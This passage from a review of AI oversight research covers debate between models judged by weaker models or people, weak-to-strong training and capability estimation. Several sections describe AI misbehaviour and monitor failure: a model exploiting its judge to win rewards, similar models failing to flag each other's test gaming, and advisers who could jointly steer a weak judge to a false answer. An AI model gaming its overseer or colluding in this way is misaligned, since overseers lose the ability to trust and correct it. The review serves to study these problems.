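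The size of the capability gap does not explain which judges benefited. Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot from debaters that solved five times as many puzzles as it did, while Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debaters much closer to its own ability. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic, but only 16–31% with one.

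In the successful pairings, debate helped mostly by making the judge approve fewer incorrect solutions. The share it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not reject many more correct ones. Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single independent critique would have done nearly as well as a debate.

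The experiment supports the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The models solved 60–74% of the tasks but judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, because a verdict has only two possible values and a guess is often right. The overseer also needs a critic that is better than the judge and honest enough to use that ability, which is a demanding condition. The critics here had no reason to deceive, and the judges ended up almost exactly as accurate as the critics. Because the experiment had only five pairings, the researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

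### Debates about unfamiliar facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and models as judges. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

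In the main experiment with people, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The study had 507 participants, but the percentages imply that only 92 were in the main debate group. For a group of that size, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if the debate had merely made people unsure and they had guessed.

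Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when groups voted after the debate and each vote was weighted in proportion to the voter's confidence. Discussing the debate before voting did not help. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

For models, the results varied:

| Judge, without an assigned belief | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
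|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, since at least one weaker model did correct its judgements. Most of the models were also far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. They did not show the same improvement, but those that began above 90% had little room to improve.

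To give the models more to correct, Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to start from a true or a false general belief. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve on average. Its copies with a true belief became slightly more accurate, but the accuracy of those with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model both to keep to an assigned perspective and to give it up if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

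### Why the two debate experiments differ

The most important difference is probably what the judge could check. A judge can test a critic's claim about a program by tracing it on a particular input, and can compare a proposed grid with the examples. But nobody can work out from the text of a debate whether a supersonic airliner flew passengers in the 1970s. The judge has to know already or decide which debater sounds more reliable. Irving and colleagues illustrated the same limit with the hidden coin.

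The debaters' roles also differed. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution, so its opinion was evidence of whether the solution was correct. Carro and colleagues always had one debater defend the false statement, and a capable model can make a false statement sound plausible in 300 words. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study test whether truth has an advantage in argument, while Elasky and colleagues' setup mainly tests whether a second opinion helps.

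The comparisons also differ. The programming and puzzle judges had to do better with a critic than with the proposer's arguments alone, while the judges of factual debates had to improve on their own earlier answers. A model that has already learned the facts in training gains little when a debate repeats them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite 2024 experiments in which Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped model judges too.

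A moderate capability gap between judge and model may also be best. Carro and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to gain much from its arguments, and that small models such as Gemma-3-4B may be too weak to evaluate them. The people in their study don't fit this pattern neatly, because they presumably knew least about the topics and still improved. The results for grid puzzles don't fit it either, so the capability gap alone is a poor predictor of whether a judge can keep up with a stronger model.

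### Advisers who settle their own disagreements

Jiang and colleagues propose a collaborative alternative to debate in which two advisers identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each may adopt the other's answer. The researchers tested it on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the advisers had given different answers, one of them correct. The advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

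| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without advisers | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading the advisers' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two advisers' answers would have given 50%, so on average the debates did not help the judges tell which adviser was right. Resolving the disagreement worked better, but no method was as accurate as accepting the better adviser's answer, though an overseer may not know in advance which adviser is better.

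The judges also contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, including when that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong answer an agreement trap. GPT-4o was especially prone to giving up correct answers. On one set of very hard questions, the judges were about 38% accurate after discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 57% when they read the advisers' separate arguments.

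The protocol therefore helps advisers improve each other's answers more than it helps a weak judge supervise the advisers. If both advisers wanted the judge to accept a false answer, they would only have to agree on it, whereas debate gives one of them a reason to object. Somewhat stronger judges also scored about three percentage points higher with debate than with disagreement resolution.

### Deferring to a system that is usually right

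Recchia and colleagues studied how confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, affects people who judge a system's answers. Many oversight experiments assign an adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%. In practice, judges will often know which answer the system actually gave and expect it to be right.

In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and could discuss each question with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not make them more accurate overall, but it improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong. In the second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching the internet. They became more confident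 in the answers, even false ones, whether or not they had guidance on how to search.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may mostly have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things that the model does not.

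A judge with fixed skills can become worse than no judge as the system improves. Suppose a judge detects 80% of a system's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions and mistakenly rejects 5% of its right ones. If the system is right 75% of the time, reversing every answer the judge rejects raises accuracy to 91%. If the system is right 99% of the time, doing the same lowers accuracy to 95%, and 86% of the judge's objections are mistaken. An overseer could reasonably still want those objections if the remaining errors are dangerous enough, but human judges will be tempted to stop objecting when most of their objections are wrong.

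### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven models, giving either the majority or the minority a false belief. Larger panels were not significantly more accurate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion made little difference to accuracy, which went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1%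 of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference. Because the researchers planted the shared errors, the experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are.

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models closely resembled each other in reward hacking, though not in every behaviour. This resemblance helps an overseer predict a new model from older ones, but it also makes the older models less suitable for checking the new one, since a model that games a test may not flag another that games it in the same way.

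The debates about programs and puzzles may have the same problem. In every pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was a copy of the proposer, and the judge came from the same family of models. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved an incorrect solution rather than invented an objection to a correct one. This could be because the critic often shared the proposer's mistake, or because the errors were simply hard to spot. An overseer could use a critic from another developer, but that model may have learned the same errors from similar training text.

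### Training a strong model with a weak judge

In the experiments described so far, the judges' verdicts had no effect on the models they judged. When the verdicts are used for training, the strong model adapts to the judge and may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies this kind of training, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as another's rewards. The researchers trained a model about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the correct answers, so they could tell when the model was rewarded without solving the problem.

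When the judge saw only the model's solution, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate throughout training, and the model got better at mathematics and stayed better. This is stronger evidence for debate than tests with fixed models, because the model was learning to win the judge's approval. But without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may also learn to exploit the judge. The problems also had definite answers, unlike many tasks that need oversight.

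The experiment recovered 45% of a "performance gap". This measure comes from weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) summarises in three steps. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers and let it label new examples. They then train a large model on these labels, some of which are wrong. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered is

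$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels is right 75% of the time, and the large model trained on correct answers is right 90% of the time. The large model trained on the small model's labels then gains 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR would be 0% if that model were only as accurate as the small model, and 100% if the wrong labels did not reduce its accuracy.

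A large model trained on labels from a smaller supervisor can surpass it if the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the correct rule. Suppose the supervisor labels invoices as genuine or fraudulent and gets 10% of them wrong at random. The large model cannot find a pattern in these mistakes, so it may learn to recognise fraud better than the supervisor. If the supervisor instead labels every foreign invoice as fraudulent, the large model can easily learn that mistake. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce such imitation by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions. This helps when the large model is right, but could also reinforce its errors.

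*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) repeats the warning that a strong model can learn its supervisor's errors, and adds that it can learn harmful goals in the same way. Systematic mistakes are therefore more serious for an overseer than random ones. The PGR does not distinguish between the two, and measuring it requires correct answers, which the overseer lacks for tasks where weak supervision is the only option.

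### Older models as a yardstick for newer ones

Overseers also need to know how large the capability gap is. Nested oversight, for example, requires steps of a suitable size. But test scores stop measuring this gap once every model gets nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the way a new model solves easy tasks reveals how well it would do on harder ones.

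The researchers used models from one half-year as a yardstick for those of the next. They selected tasks that the three best older models had all solved and kept only correct solutions, so the models could not be ranked by their number of correct answers. A language model then compared the records of two models' work and judged which model was more capable. The researchers used many such comparisons to estimate each new model's ability on a scale that also measures task difficulty. They checked the estimates against the new models' results on harder tasks.

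For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the ability estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average older one. Typical errors were therefore about 0.5 and 1.2 units on the ability scale. The estimates did not get worse for models that were further ahead of the best older one. In a separate test on programming, they also beat the baseline for all six commercial models, even with the models' reasoning hidden, but the improvement in mathematics and science was not statistically significant.

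The method failed on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. These models rely on a long chain of thought and were much better at mathematics than earlier ones. Judges from late 2024 underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for other new models of the same period, so an overseer who relied on these comparisons would have judged ordinary progress accurately but badly underestimated the one sudden advance. Removing the written reasoning from the records roughly halved the error for the reasoning models, so the unfamiliar length of the text explains at most part of it.
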